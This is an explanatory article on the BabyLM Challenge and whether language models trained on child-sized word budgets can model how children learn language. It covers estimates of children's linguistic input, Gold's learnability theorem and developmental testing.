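# Why training on 100 million words does not make a language model a model of how children learn language

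## The 100-million-word budget and the claim made for it

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to words in text. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT have been trained on trillions of words. By about the age of twelve, a person has heard or read fewer than 100 million words and has been speaking fluently for years. Since 2023, a yearly competition called the BabyLM Challenge has invited researchers to train language models within that limit. The organisers want to make training more efficient, and they also hope that models trained on a child-sized amount of language will help explain how children learn it. Linguists and computer scientists disagree about how much the limit helps with that second goal.

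### How a language model learns

At the start of training the network is a large set of numbers, its parameters, with random values. Software cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds them to the network in stretches. For each position the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose the text reads "the dog chased the cat" and the network, after the first four words, gives "cat" a probability of one in eight. The training program looks up the word that really came next and computes the error: the negative logarithm of the probability which that word received. Psycholinguists call this quantity surprisal. In bits (logarithms to base 2), a probability of one in eight gives a surprisal of 3, one in two gives 1, and certainty gives 0. Over a text of N tokens, training drives down the average:

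L = −(1/N) · Σ log₂ p(tokenᵢ | context of tokenᵢ)

The program then works out, for each parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this with the next batch of text. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes a small baseline model with about 31 million parameters, which were adjusted 9,914 times, once for every 16,384 tokens. The model processed about 162 million tokens in total, over ten passes through a corpus of 10 million words. Nobody labels nouns or marks sentences as wrong during this process. Such a model learns whatever grammar it does because grammar makes words easier to predict.

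GPT models predict each word from the words before it. Masked models, such as BERT, fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Masked models and hybrids of the two designs have tended to score best in the BabyLM Challenge. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, a review from the philosophy of science, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) question the use of such models to study children, because children learn to produce sentences as well as judge them, and a purely masked model does not generate text.

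An epoch is one full pass through the training text. Large commercial models are trained on so much text that little of it needs repeating, but repetition helps a good deal with a small corpus, and most teams make several passes. A checkpoint is a copy of the model that researchers save partway through training and can test later as if training had stopped there. A series of checkpoints is the closest equivalent a language model has to a child's development.

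A language model produces probabilities rather than judgements of acceptability, so researchers usually test its grammar with minimal pairs: two sentences that differ in one point, one acceptable and one not. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "John tried to win" and "John tried himself to win". The model passes if it gives the first sentence a higher probability than the second. A next-word model's probability for a sentence is the product of its probabilities for the successive words. For a masked model, researchers hide each word in turn and add up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives the hidden words. On a standardised scale where 0 is the average, English speakers rated the first sentence at 1.45 and the second at −0.87.

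The example also has a weakness because its bad sentence is one word longer. Each extra word multiplies the sentence's probability by another number below one, so a model with no grasp of "try" would probably get this pair right. Test designers therefore try to match the two sentences in length and in how common their words are. The most widely used collection, BLiMP (the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs), has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, which a program generated from templates. Random guessing scores 50%.

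### The BabyLM Challenge

The competition grew out of a complaint that training corpora had grown by orders of magnitude while work on training with human-sized amounts of text had hardly advanced. In January 2023, Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues (2023), in *Call for Papers*, offered two fixed corpora, of about 100 million and 10 million words, and a common set of tests. They based the larger figure on an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of twelve, and rounded up. A "loose" track also allowed non-linguistic data such as images or sound. The first round drew 31 papers and 162 models.

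The engineering aim is data-efficient training. With a small corpus, researchers can test new designs quickly and apply the good ones to larger models or to languages that have little written text. It also lets university groups take part in work that had become limited to large companies. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025), which reports on the first round, mentions anecdotes that a basic setting of BERT, the share of words hidden during training, stayed badly tuned for years even though hundreds or even thousands of papers relied on it. Full-scale experiments are too expensive for anyone to check everything.

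The scientific aim is to make language models more useful for studying human learning, and the organisers see two ways small models could help. Researchers can add a feature of the child's situation to a model's training, such as pictures or a conversation partner, and see whether the model learns more from the same number of words. They can also run controlled experiments on a model that nobody could run on a child, and the results are more likely to apply to children when the model's circumstances are closer to a child's.

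For the first two years the rules capped the text but not the number of passes through it. The organisers defended this partly by arguing that people, too, can return to what they remember hearing. The winning team of 2023 trained its 100-million-word model for over 450 passes, or about 45 billion words in total, and its 10-million-word model for over 2,000 passes, or about 20 billion words. In *Bigger is not always better*, Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025) retrained the winning design for only 20 passes on the larger corpus, and its BLiMP score fell by about two percentage points, so most of the benefit of repetition had come early. The hundreds of extra passes still gave the winner a lead over other entries. In 2025 the organisers limited the total number of words a model could process, counting repeats, because they judged that many repetitions implausible for a child and unfair to teams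 with less computing power.

The 2026 edition keeps that ceiling. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules, including the checkpoint schedule. The checkpoint counts below follow from that schedule, for a model that uses its full allowance.

| Track, 2026 | Training text | Total exposure, repeats included | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 million words | 1 billion words | 28 |
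| Strict-Small | 10 million words | 100 million words | 19 |
| Multilingual | 100 million tokens of English, Dutch and Chinese | 1 billion words | 28 |

Teams must save a checkpoint after every million words up to 10 million, then every 10 million up to 100 million, and, in the two larger tracks, every 100 million up to a billion. One reason, according to Choshen and colleagues, is that researchers can then compare a model's course of learning with children's. Teams may use the organisers' corpus or assemble their own. They may also add images, or feedback from a teacher model as long as the text it writes stays within the word limit. Earlier years had separate tracks for images and teacher feedback, but these attracted few entries, none of which beat the organisers' image baselines or the best text-only models.

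The tests have also changed. According to *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), which describes one team's models, the 2026 evaluation has three parts. The first consists of probability comparisons such as BLiMP. In the second, the team trains the model a little further on a specific task, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The third, "human likeness", compares a model's surprisal with the time people take to read each word, and compares the order in which words become predictable during training with the ages at which children learn them. In 2023 a similar word-learning comparison was optional, and seven teams ran it.

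### What a cognitive model has to match

A cognitive model is meant to explain how people do something, beyond producing the same result. A calculator, for example, adds correctly but doesn't explain how a pupil learns to add. Bazin and colleagues distinguish two scientific uses of language models that are easy to confuse. Researchers may use a model as a proof of concept, to find out whether some ingredient is necessary for a task. Or they may use it to reverse-engineer the mind, which requires the model to match human performance on the task under roughly the conditions that people face.

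Reverse engineering how a child learns a language requires a model that meets three conditions. It should learn from the same input as the child. It should end up with the same knowledge of the language as an ordinary speaker. And it should develop as children do, mastering early what they master early, after a comparable amount of language, and making the same errors along the way.

A word limit addresses only part of the first of these. Children's input is mostly speech, in which nothing marks where one word ends and the next begins, whereas a model gets text already divided into units. Children hear a sentence only once, but they hear it in a situation and from people who respond to them, which are advantages the model lacks. Wilcox and colleagues think that ready-made word boundaries matter little for questions about syntax and meaning. They consider the quantity of text the advantage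 most likely to distort the comparison, which is why it is capped.

The content of the text matters too. In the 2023 corpus, about 56% of the words came from transcribed or scripted speech, a much higher share than in ordinary training text. But film subtitles made up 31% and the two versions of Wikipedia 25%, while speech addressed to children made up only 5%. This was partly because fewer than 10 million words of transcribed child-directed speech were then available. The 2026 corpus includes 28.4 million words from CHILDES, the main archive of recorded conversations with children, up from 4.2 million.

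In 2023, the corpus for the 10-million-word track was a tenth of the 100-million-word corpus, sampled in the same proportions. It held 0.44 million words of speech to children, 3.09 million of film subtitles and 2.5 million of Wikipedia. Ten million words is roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years, but a model trained on this corpus got a smaller sample of the mix that was supposed to represent a twelve-year-old's input, not a toddler's.

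A word limit does not establish that a model meets the other two demands, so both have to be tested. A minimal-pair score at the end of training is evidence about the end state, but testing the route the model took to get there requires comparing checkpoints with records of what children know at each age.

### The objection, and what the organisers infer

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues published their objection before the results of the first competition were in. Cutting the training data to 100 million words, they wrote, "still falls short of the requirement for an adequate model of language acquisition". They accept that a native speaker's knowledge can rest on about that many words. But they argue that children acquire different parts of a language at different times, some of them on a tenth of the words or less, and that a single test after 100 million words cannot show this. They ask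 for comparisons with children during training, one phenomenon at a time. They also welcome small models for their engineering value and their possible contribution to the study of the mind.

The organisers concede much of this. Wilcox and colleagues write that the first challenge showed that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized corpus, though this was "not yet achieved through cognitively plausible mechanisms". They point out that the standard architecture keeps every word of the context available at once, unlike human working memory, and that most of the winning model's refinements concern optimisation and have no obvious counterpart in a child. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), a technical report on a 2026 entry, describes the competition as one that "does not require a complete simulation of a child". After the 2025 round, Charpentier and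 colleagues wrote that the best methods were also producing better cognitive models, but they specified models of language *processing*. That is a claim about how people handle words as they read, and it leaves open how they learned them.

So the dispute is over what one may infer from a small model that does well. The organisers care most about what such a model implies for the poverty of the stimulus, an argument that goes back to Noam Chomsky in the 1960s. The sentences a child hears are compatible with many different grammars, yet children settle on the right one. Nativists conclude that children must have inborn constraints on what a grammar can be. If a network without such constraints reaches the right generalisations from no more evidence than a child has, then those generalisations can in principle be learned from that evidence. Wilcox and colleagues call this an existence proof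 and say that it would not show that children learn this way. The model need not resemble a child in every respect, but it must not have an unfair advantage. The word limit removes one such advantage, since a model trained on a trillion words could not show that the evidence a child has is enough.

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also reply that an existence proof is only as good as the test behind it. If a model can pass the test by a shortcut unrelated to grammar, its success proves nothing about grammar. Bazin and colleagues, who reviewed results from the first three rounds and related studies, conclude that current small models have not refuted the stimulus argument. They are responding to psycholinguists and philosophers who cite the challenge as though it had refuted the argument, and they note that the organisers never claimed it did.

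Time also matters to the existence proof, perhaps more than the 100-million figure suggests, because poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments rest partly on how quickly children learn. If a child gets a construction right at three, a model that gets it right after twelve years' worth of evidence has not shown that three years' worth is enough. Wilcox and colleagues themselves say that, at a minimum, the model should train on no more examples of the phenomenon than a human learner typically meets. For anything children learn early, that is a much tighter limit than 100 million words.

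## How many words children hear and how many models read

Researchers estimate how many words a child hears between birth and age twelve by recording some families for some of the time and extrapolating. Their estimates for a five-year-old range from about 6 million to 60 million words, and the BabyLM limit is based on one of these estimates.

### How researchers count the words

Many recent figures come from the LENA system (Language Environment Analysis), which combines a recorder that the child wears all day in a vest pocket with software that processes the sound afterwards. *How many words are Australian children hearing in the first year* explains that the software estimates how many words adults speak within about ten feet of the child, whether or not they are speaking to the child. The estimate leaves out television. In the developers' own test on 70 hours of recordings, the software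 and human transcribers agreed on adult speech 82% of the time. For Mandarin, *The home language environment and early language ability in rural Southwestern China* cites a correlation of 0.73 between the software's word counts and human ones.

The BabyLM budget is based on a study that used this device, *Mapping the Early Language Environment Using All-Day Recordings and Automated Analysis*, by Gilkerson, Richards and colleagues (2017). Children between 2 and 48 months old wore the recorder for one day a month, which produced 3,213 twelve-hour recordings. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) takes from this study an average of about 13,000 words a day, or 19 million in the first four years. Because the recordings stop at age four, Warstadt and colleagues extended the yearly figures to age twelve by multiplication, which assumes that a schoolchild hears words at the same rate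 as a toddler and reads nothing.

An older method is to visit a family for an hour at a time and transcribe everything that is said. Betty Hart and Todd Risley did this for two and a half years in the research behind their 1995 book, and researchers still use their counts. A transcript is more accurate than an automatic estimate, but the recorded hour has to represent all the unrecorded ones, and parents may talk more while a researcher is listening. For a group of 44 infants, hour-long home videos contained two to four times as many nouns per minute as day-long audio recordings. The two methods also give different rates for speech overall. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, averaged transcripts from 42 children and got 1,537 words an hour, while the 13,000 words a day from the wearable recorder come to about 1,080 an hour over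 a twelve-hour day.

Recording nearly everything would remove the need to extrapolate, and one project has come close. Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues (2026), in *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project*, put cameras and microphones in the main living areas of 15 American homes with 17 infants and recorded 12 to 14 hours a day, for a median of 944 days. Their software transcribed the minutes in which it detected speech, then used the video to identify those when the infant was probably in the room. In the eight fully processed homes, these minutes made up 23% to 60% of the recorded time. They found that each household has its own stable pattern of word use, which occasional samples miss.

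Their checks show that counts of home speech remain uncertain even when all the sound is recorded. When two people transcribed the same clips, the error rate between them was 49%, about the same as between the software and a person. Much of the speech in a home is half-audible or comes from the next room, so transcribers have to decide what to include. The totals were more reliable than the wording, with a correlation of 0.84 between the number of words the software found in a clip and the number a person found.

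### Why the estimates differ tenfold

Some of the variation reflects real differences between homes. Among children aged two to four who wore recorders at home, the number of adult words in a day ranged from 3,177 in one family to 45,478 in another. Gilkerson and colleagues found that children in poorer homes heard fewer adult words, although homes with similar incomes also differed a great deal.

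The largest differences are between societies, in how much speech is addressed to the child. *Child-Directed Speech Is Infrequent in a Forager-Farmer Population* (Cristia, Dupoux and colleagues, 2019) studied the Tsimane, who farm, fish and hunt in lowland Bolivia. Anthropology students lived in six villages and, every half hour during their observation periods, noted up to two things that each person in a cluster of houses was doing. From 43,903 such observations, the researchers estimated that people talked to a child under four for less than one minute per daylight hour. Other people present at the same times and places were spoken to about four times as much.

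An unusual strength of the method is that the observers were recording all kinds of behaviour, so they had little reason to look for speech, and the families had little reason to talk more for their benefit. But the form had room for only one conversation partner. If a mother spoke to three children at once, the observation counted as speech directed at nobody. The result is an estimate of one-to-one speech, and a Tsimane child hears much more than that. According to Medical Xpress' *Researchers study the universality of language acquisition* (2017), about eight people surround the child at any moment, and their conversations take up around ten minutes an hour.

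The number of words a child hears depends heavily on whether overheard speech counts. Cristia and colleagues tabulate earlier video recordings of one-year-olds in Chicago and in a Mayan village in Mexico. The Chicago children heard 605 utterances addressed to them for every 55 addressed to the Mayan children, an elevenfold difference. With overheard utterances added, the totals are 946 and 275, a 3.4-fold difference.

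Children also differ in who they hear. Other children produced 60% of all sentences around the Mayan one-year-olds and 90% by the age of three. For American children, the share stayed near 10%. A device that counts only adult words would miss most of what a Mayan three-year-old hears.

Researchers disagree about how much children learn from speech that is not meant for them. Cristia and colleagues cite evidence from several societies that speech addressed to the child does more for vocabulary than overheard speech does. But *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words* reports on Tseltal Mayan infants in southern Mexico, who spend most of the day on their mothers' backs. The researchers tested 21 of them, aged 5 to 15 months, on common nouns by tracking where they looked when they heard each word. Including overheard speech greatly changes estimates of how many words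 children hear. *A cross-linguistic examination of young children's everyday language experiences* found that children in every group it compared, in North America and elsewhere, heard more speech between adults than speech addressed to them. Counting only speech addressed to the child would therefore have missed more than half of what those children heard, and about a third of the utterances in the Chicago recordings. The BabyLM budget includes overheard speech.

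### From words a month to a child's age

The most widely used bounds on how many words children hear come from Frank (2023), *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*. Frank takes a million words a month as a rough upper limit and 100,000 for children who grow up hearing little language. At those rates, a five-year-old has heard between 6 and 60 million words. By age twenty, the upper figure for speech alone would be about 240 million. Someone who also reads two or three 100,000-word books a week takes in another 10 million or so words a year, and Frank puts the upper bound for a twenty-year-old who reads a lot at around 400 million.

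His 2026 paper keeps the same monthly range and adds an average of 561,000 words a month, based on 1,537 words an hour and 365 waking hours a month. At that rate, a child hears about 34 million words by the age of five. Frank checked four other sets of recordings and found no clear change in the hourly rate between 8 and 36 months, so a constant rate is a fair assumption for the first three years.

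The table below uses each published rate to estimate how many words a child has heard by age five and at what age the total reaches 100 million. The estimates assume a constant rate and leave out reading.

| Estimate | Words a year | Total by age five | Age at 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank (2023), lower bound | 1.2 million | 6 million | 83 |
| Warstadt and colleagues, low end | 2 million | 10 million | 50 |
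| Wearable recorder, average | 4.7 million | 24 million | 21 |
| Frank (2026), average | 6.7 million | 34 million | 15 |
| Warstadt and colleagues, high end | 7 million | 35 million | 14 |
| Vázquez Martínez and colleagues | 10 million | 50 million | 10 |
| Frank (2023), upper bound | 12 million | 60 million | 8 |

The usual description of 100 million words as a child's input by the start of adolescence fits a fairly talkative home. A child at the upper bound reaches that total at eight, or before seven if the child could read at Frank's pace from the age of five. A child at the lower bound would need a lifetime. Frank estimates that being one standard deviation above or below the 2026 average changes the number of words a child hears by a factor of 1.71, so one child would reach 100 million words at about nine and the other at about twenty-five.

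The smaller BabyLM corpus of 10 million words looks closer to a young child's experience. At Frank's average rate, a child hears that much in about eighteen months, but within his bounds it could take anywhere from ten months to eight years.

### The gap between children and large models

Companies often keep their training set sizes secret. Among older models with public figures, OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on 500 billion tokens and DeepMind's Chinchilla on a trillion. Frank wrote in 2026 that developers now routinely train even open models on trillions of words, and Bazin and colleagues give the same figure for current models.

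Researchers state the gap in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For a model trained on one trillion words, set against the average five-year-old's 34 million, it is

log₁₀(1,000,000,000,000 / 34,000,000) ≈ 4.5

For a model trained on one trillion words, the gap is 4.2 orders of magnitude against the upper bound of 60 million words heard by a child, and 5.2 against the lower bound of 6 million. Training on ten trillion words adds one to each figure. The uncertainty about children changes the gap by only one order of magnitude, so a better count isn't needed to conclude that large models read tens of thousands of times more words than a child hears.

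A limit of 100 million words removes four of these orders of magnitude. A BabyLM model trained on that many words has still read about 1.7 times as many words as a five-year-old has heard if we take the upper bound for the child, and about 17 times as many if we take the lower bound. The uncertainty about children matters here because the size of the gap depends on the child.

### Repetition and ready-made words

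A model can read its training text more than once, so a limit on the text's length does not determine how much the model reads. The current rules allow at most a billion words of exposure, or ten epochs over 100 million words. At Frank's average rate, a person would need about 150 years to hear that many. A billion words is 17 times the upper bound on what a five-year-old has heard and 170 times the lower bound.

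The original *Call for Papers* gave three reasons for setting no limit on epochs, or passes through the training data: people can go on learning from what they remember, training at this scale usually needs several passes to reach its best performance, and the organisers wanted to leave teams free to experiment. Warstadt and colleagues conceded that people are unlikely to process language in anything like epochs, but pointed to neuroscience research on memory replay, in which the brain reactivates earlier experience. Bazin and colleagues object that the call for the second round simply asserted the point about memory, although it rests on strong assumptions about how children learn syntax. The organisers have since moved closer to their critics. Choshen and colleagues write that children are not repeatedly exposed to their input, but allow that memories may contribute something to learning.

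How much it matters that a model reads the same text several times depends on the claim the model is meant to support. Repetition adds no new sentences, so if a model learns a rule after ten passes, the evidence for the rule was in the text, which is all an existence proof requires. A claim about *how* children learn is harder to defend, because the model gets every sentence again word for word, whereas a child can go back only to what they remember. Replaying memories could substitute for another pass only if those memories preserved a great deal of exact wording.

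Training repeatedly on the same text also takes more computation, and *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports a strong correlation between the amount of computation a team used in training and its score. Some of the difference between two models with the same word limit therefore reflects how long their teams trained them. The organisers still limit words rather than computation, partly because it is unclear whether a BabyLM entry uses more computation than a child's brain does.

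Comparing word counts also favours the model, because a child must first find the words in speech. In *Cognitive science in the era of artificial intelligence*, Dupoux (2018) describes a circular problem. Knowing that "light" and "right" are different words helps a child discover that English treats *l* and *r* as different sounds, but recognising those words requires telling the sounds apart. Frank's average of 561,000 words a month applies to newborns too, who can't yet pick out most of those words, so a count of words spoken near an infant overstates what the infant can use. Dupoux proposes training models on the sound itself. Some researchers do this, but *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input* (2026), a review of such work, found no model designed to directly implement a specific theory of early language development.

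### Three explanations of the gap

Frank's 2023 article offers three explanations of how children manage with so little language, and he thinks that more than one may be right.

Children may start with an advantage over language models. Some researchers believe that infants have inborn "core knowledge" of objects, agents and events. Others think that the brain's structure lets such knowledge emerge quickly. On either view, evolution has prepared children to understand these things before they hear any words, while a network that starts from random parameters has to learn the equivalent from its text.

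Children also see, touch and taste the things that people talk about, so they can connect words to things outside language. A text-only model has to infer what the world is like from words alone. If this explains why children need fewer words, pictures should help a small model, but they have not done so in the BabyLM Challenge. That result is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the cause may be how current networks combine pictures with text, as the organisers suggest.

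The third explanation is social. Adults often simplify what they say to a child, and much of it is said in conversation with the child. Frank sees a parallel in chatbots, which developers train further on people's ratings of their answers. He thinks this interactive stage is probably why products such as ChatGPT respond appropriately in conversation. The Tsimane data are some evidence against at least the simplest form of this explanation, because Tsimane children learn their language with very little one-to-one speech from anyone.

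In 2026 Frank added another candidate, that children get more out of each word as they grow older.

He also warns that part of the gap may come from how researchers test models and children. Large models are typically tested on complex reasoning problems, sometimes ones that were in their training data. Children get simple tasks with a lot of help from the experimenter, and most experiments with them use objects or pictures that a text-only model can't process. Frank still expects a gap to remain, because adults who can do most of what the models' tests require have encountered far less language than the models have.

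### What a word count can show

A limit on word count is most useful for showing that something can be learned from that much text. If a model learns from only 5 million words something that children know at five, critics need an objection other than the amount of text.

To compare a model with children, the limit on its training words should match what children have heard by the age being studied. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) examines how networks learn to form questions, which children do in a largely adult-like way between three and five. The researchers trained their networks on 8.5 million words of conversation with children and compared that with the 10 to 33 million words that American children hear by age three, based on Hart and Risley's figures. If the networks had succeeded, excess data could not have explained it. The researchers chose a small corpus partly because no larger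 one of the right kind existed.

The word limit for a model should also suit the children who hear the least. Dupoux points out that the amount of speech around infants varies by more than a factor of ten, while the age at which they begin to babble in syllables varies by less than a factor of two. If babbling required a fixed amount of input, some children would start at six months and others at five years. Vocabulary size and sentence complexity do respond to input, so the argument does not cover everything a child learns. But for abilities that all children acquire at about the same age, the fair limit for a model is the smallest input that is enough for a child. Frank's lower bound puts that at 3.6 million words by age three.

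## Learning in the limit and why the end state is not enough

A limit such as 3.6 million words by age three means that a learner must know certain things by the time it has heard that many words. The best-known mathematical definition of language learning sets no such deadline, and researchers who test a model only at the end of training can't tell whether it met one.

### Gold's definition

E. Mark Gold introduced the definition in 1964, as Shafer notes in *Language Identification in the Limit* (2021), and published his main theorems in 1967. He treated a language as a set of sentences and a sentence as a finite string of words. Learning then becomes a guessing game:

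1. A teacher chooses a target language from a fixed class of candidates. The learner may have information about the class built in, but it does not know which language the teacher chose.
2. The learner receives sentences of the target language one at a time, for ever. They can come in any order and repeat, but every sentence of the language must turn up sooner or later.
3. After each sentence, the learner names one language as its guess.
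4. The learner succeeds if, from some finite point onwards, all its guesses are the same and correct.
5. The class is learnable if a single learner succeeds for every language in it and every stream the teacher could produce.

Gold called this identification in the limit. The learner never knows that it has succeeded, because the next sentence could always force it to change its guess.

In this version the learner gets only correct sentences, which Gold called a text. In another version, with an "informant", it also gets ungrammatical strings marked as such. Pinker (1979), in *Formal models of language learning*, reviewed the evidence available then and concluded that children seem to learn from a text, because parents seldom corrected their children's grammar and the children took little notice of the corrections.

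### Why correct sentences may not be enough

Some classes of languages are easy to learn from a text. If every candidate language has a finite number of sentences, the learner can guess that the language consists of the sentences heard so far. Once every sentence has appeared, the guess is right and never changes again.

Adding a single infinite language to the class makes it unlearnable. Pinker points out that English speakers can always lengthen a sentence by putting "he insists that" in front of it. Repeating this gives an infinite language, L∞, that contains "it rains", "he insists that it rains", "he insists that he insists that it rains" and so on. Let L₁ contain only the first of these sentences, L₂ the first two, and Lₙ the first n. Every Lₙ is finite, so it belongs to the class too.

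For any learner, however clever, a teacher can now construct a stream that defeats it. Johnson (2004), in *Gold’s Theorem and Cognitive Science*, gives a version of the argument. The teacher repeats "it rains" until the learner guesses L₁, then adds the second sentence and repeats the two until the learner guesses L₂, and so on. There are two possible outcomes:

- At some stage n the learner never guesses Lₙ. The teacher then goes on repeating the n sentences for ever, which is a legitimate stream for Lₙ, and the learner has failed to learn Lₙ.
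- The learner makes the right guess at every stage. The stream then eventually includes every sentence of L∞, but the learner has changed its mind infinitely often, so it has failed to learn L∞.

The difficulty is that a learner who guesses too large a language never hears a sentence that contradicts the guess. An informant would contradict it by marking one of the extra strings as ungrammatical.

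Johnson lists several published misreadings of this theorem. The difficulty it identifies comes from how the candidate languages are related to each other, not from how complicated any one of them is. A learner that always guesses English learns English perfectly. The theorem also covers every possible learner, including those with poor memories or built-in strategies such as preferring simple rules. Nativists have used it to argue that children must begin with a restricted class of candidate languages, and a suitable restriction would remove the difficulty.

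Another solution is to drop the requirement that the learner succeed on every stream of sentences, including streams designed to mislead it. If sentences arrive with steady frequencies, the absence of a sentence becomes evidence that it is ungrammatical. Chater and Vitányi find that an ideal learner that chooses the hypothesis giving the shortest description of the data can learn from correct sentences alone, under fairly weak assumptions.

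Suppose, for example, that a loose grammar allows 16 sentences and a strict grammar allows only four of them, with the allowed sentences equally likely under each grammar. Recording which sentence occurred takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits under the loose grammar and log₂ 4 = 2 bits under the strict one. If the strict grammar's rules take 20 more bits to write down, its total description is shorter once the learner has heard more than ten sentences, provided all of them were among the four. Training a language model to minimise average surprisal also favours the strict grammar, because it gives each sentence that occurs a higher probability. Gold's theorem therefore does not prove that language models cannot learn grammar from text.

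### Learning without a deadline

Gold's definition requires the learner to reach the correct guess in finite time, but it sets no upper bound on that time. Johnson shows that for some learnable classes, a suitable stream can delay any successful learner for as long as one likes. Adding a deadline of n sentences on every stream would make learning impossible whenever two candidate languages share a sentence. The teacher could repeat that sentence n times and, whichever language the learner then guessed, continue with the other.

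Pinker calculated how many grammars a learner with this freedom might have to search. Gold's most general method is to list every grammar in the class and move to the next whenever the current one conflicts with the data. Pinker considered only finite-state grammars, the simplest kind that can generate infinitely many sentences, with seven words and seven internal symbols. There are 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 possible rules that replace an internal symbol with a word and an internal symbol. A grammar can include or omit each rule, which gives 2³⁴³, or about 10¹⁰³, grammars. Faster search methods existed, but one of them still took an IBM 360 computer several minutes to infer a grammar with two words and two internal symbols.

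Johnson proposes a separate notion for what children do. He calls a class of languages "acquirable" if almost any normal child, in almost any normal environment, learns the language or something close enough to it between ages one and five. He cites an estimate that a child needs about 4.28 million sentences. At five words a sentence, that would be about 21 million words, or a fifth of the BabyLM budget. Neither notion implies the other, because Gold's requires success even on bizarre streams that no child meets, while Johnson's requires learning within a few years.

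In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan replaced identifying the language with a task closer to speaking, in which the learner must, after some finite point, produce only new sentences that belong to the language. They proved that this is possible from correct sentences alone for any countable collection of infinite languages. Li, Raman and Tewari then worked out which collections need only a number of examples fixed in advance. That number limits how much data a learner needs for the language as a whole, but it does not predict whether the learner will master word order before passive sentences.

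### Conditions on a theory of acquisition

Pinker set out six conditions that a theory of how children learn language should meet:

- Learnability: its mechanisms are powerful enough to acquire a human language.
- Equipotentiality: they work for any human language and are not tailored to, say, English.
- Time: they succeed within the time children normally take, about three years for the basic components.
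- Input: they need no kind or amount of information that children lack.
- Developmental: the theory predicts intermediate stages that agree with what researchers observe in children.
- Cognitive: the mechanisms are consistent with what is known about children's memory, perception, attention and other faculties.

Gold's method searches through a list of grammars. To learn an infinite language, it needs examples of ungrammatical sentences labelled as such, which children do not seem to get, and it takes too long. Pinker adds that the method would have to test each grammar against every sentence heard so far, and nobody supposes that children remember them all. It also replaces whole grammars, whereas children seem to add and modify individual rules. So a learner can arrive at the right language without learning it the way children do.

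In these terms, a BabyLM entry's word limit is relevant to the input condition, and its final score is relevant to learnability. Neither tests the developmental condition. A limit of 100 million words is also too loose for the time condition, since a child hearing words at Frank's average rate would hear about 20 million in three years.

Charles Yang, who co-wrote the 2023 critique of small models, made similar demands in his 2002 book *Knowledge and Learning in Natural Language*. He wanted a model of acquisition to be formally sufficient, meaning that it reaches the adult grammar from realistic input, and developmentally compatible, meaning that its development matches what is known about children's development. In his own model, a child starts with several candidate grammars, each with a weight. For each sentence, the child picks a grammar at random according to the weights, then raises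 that grammar's weight if the grammar can analyse the sentence and lowers the weight if it cannot.

Suppose there are two candidates, the right one has weight p, and it can analyse every sentence. The average change in p for each sentence is

Δp = γ · c · (1 − p)

where γ is the learning rate and c is the share of sentences that the wrong grammar cannot analyse. If p starts at 0.5, it reaches 0.95 after about 2.3/(γc) sentences on average. Now suppose that 5% of sentences count against the wrong option for one rule and only 1% for another. The child will learn both rules, but the second will take five times as long. A researcher can count the relevant sentences in recordings of parents' speech and check whether children learn the rules in the predicted order.

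### Equal scores and opposite routes

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues applied the developmental demand to language models and concluded that "successful learning in the limit (e.g., 100M word) is not sufficient". Their phrase stretches Gold's term. His learner has unlimited time and has to get the language exactly right, whereas 100 million words is a finite sample and a benchmark score measures partial success. In both cases, only the outcome counts.

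In all the languages studied so far, they write, children acquire inflections, case marking, word order and the major sentence transformations very early. English-speaking children learn passives, cleft sentences such as "it was Mary who left", and some patterns of word formation much later, though children learning other languages may master the equivalents earlier. A model could learn all of these from 100 million words, in any order and with any amount of data for each. The authors' main example is a network that learned the regular English past tense, but from about ten times as many verbs as children know when they learn it.

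In this invented example, children master basic word order by about 10 million words and passives only much later. Two models, A and B, take minimal-pair tests on both constructions during training. Their scores are percentages correct, and guessing would give 50.

| Words read | A: word order | A: passives | B: word order | B: passives | Average for A and for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 60 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 55 |
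| 10 million | 95 | 55 | 55 | 95 | 75 |
| 50 million | 95 | 75 | 75 | 95 | 85 |
| 100 million | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

At 100 million words the models are indistinguishable, but A learned the constructions in the same order as the children and B learned them in the reverse order. Because the models' averages are equal at every checkpoint, researchers have to compare each construction separately to see this difference. The number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of constructions. The 12 broad grammatical phenomena in BLiMP could be mastered in 12! (about 479 million) different orders with the same final score.

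The same critics have begun to build tests of this kind. In *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models*, Vázquez Martínez and Yang (2026) evaluate models on English determiners such as "a" and "the", which young children learn early and accurately. They use quantitative measures from research on child language to compare the models directly with children.

### What an existence proof needs

The defence of testing only the end state comes from the existence-proof argument, which Warstadt and Bowman (2022) set out in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition* before the BabyLM Challenge began.

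This argument is aimed at claims that no learner without a particular inborn constraint can acquire knowledge K from data D. A single learner that acquires K from D without the constraint refutes such a claim, however it got there. Model B did not learn things in the order children do, but if it has no built-in grammar, it still shows that word order and passives can be learned from its 100 million words without one.

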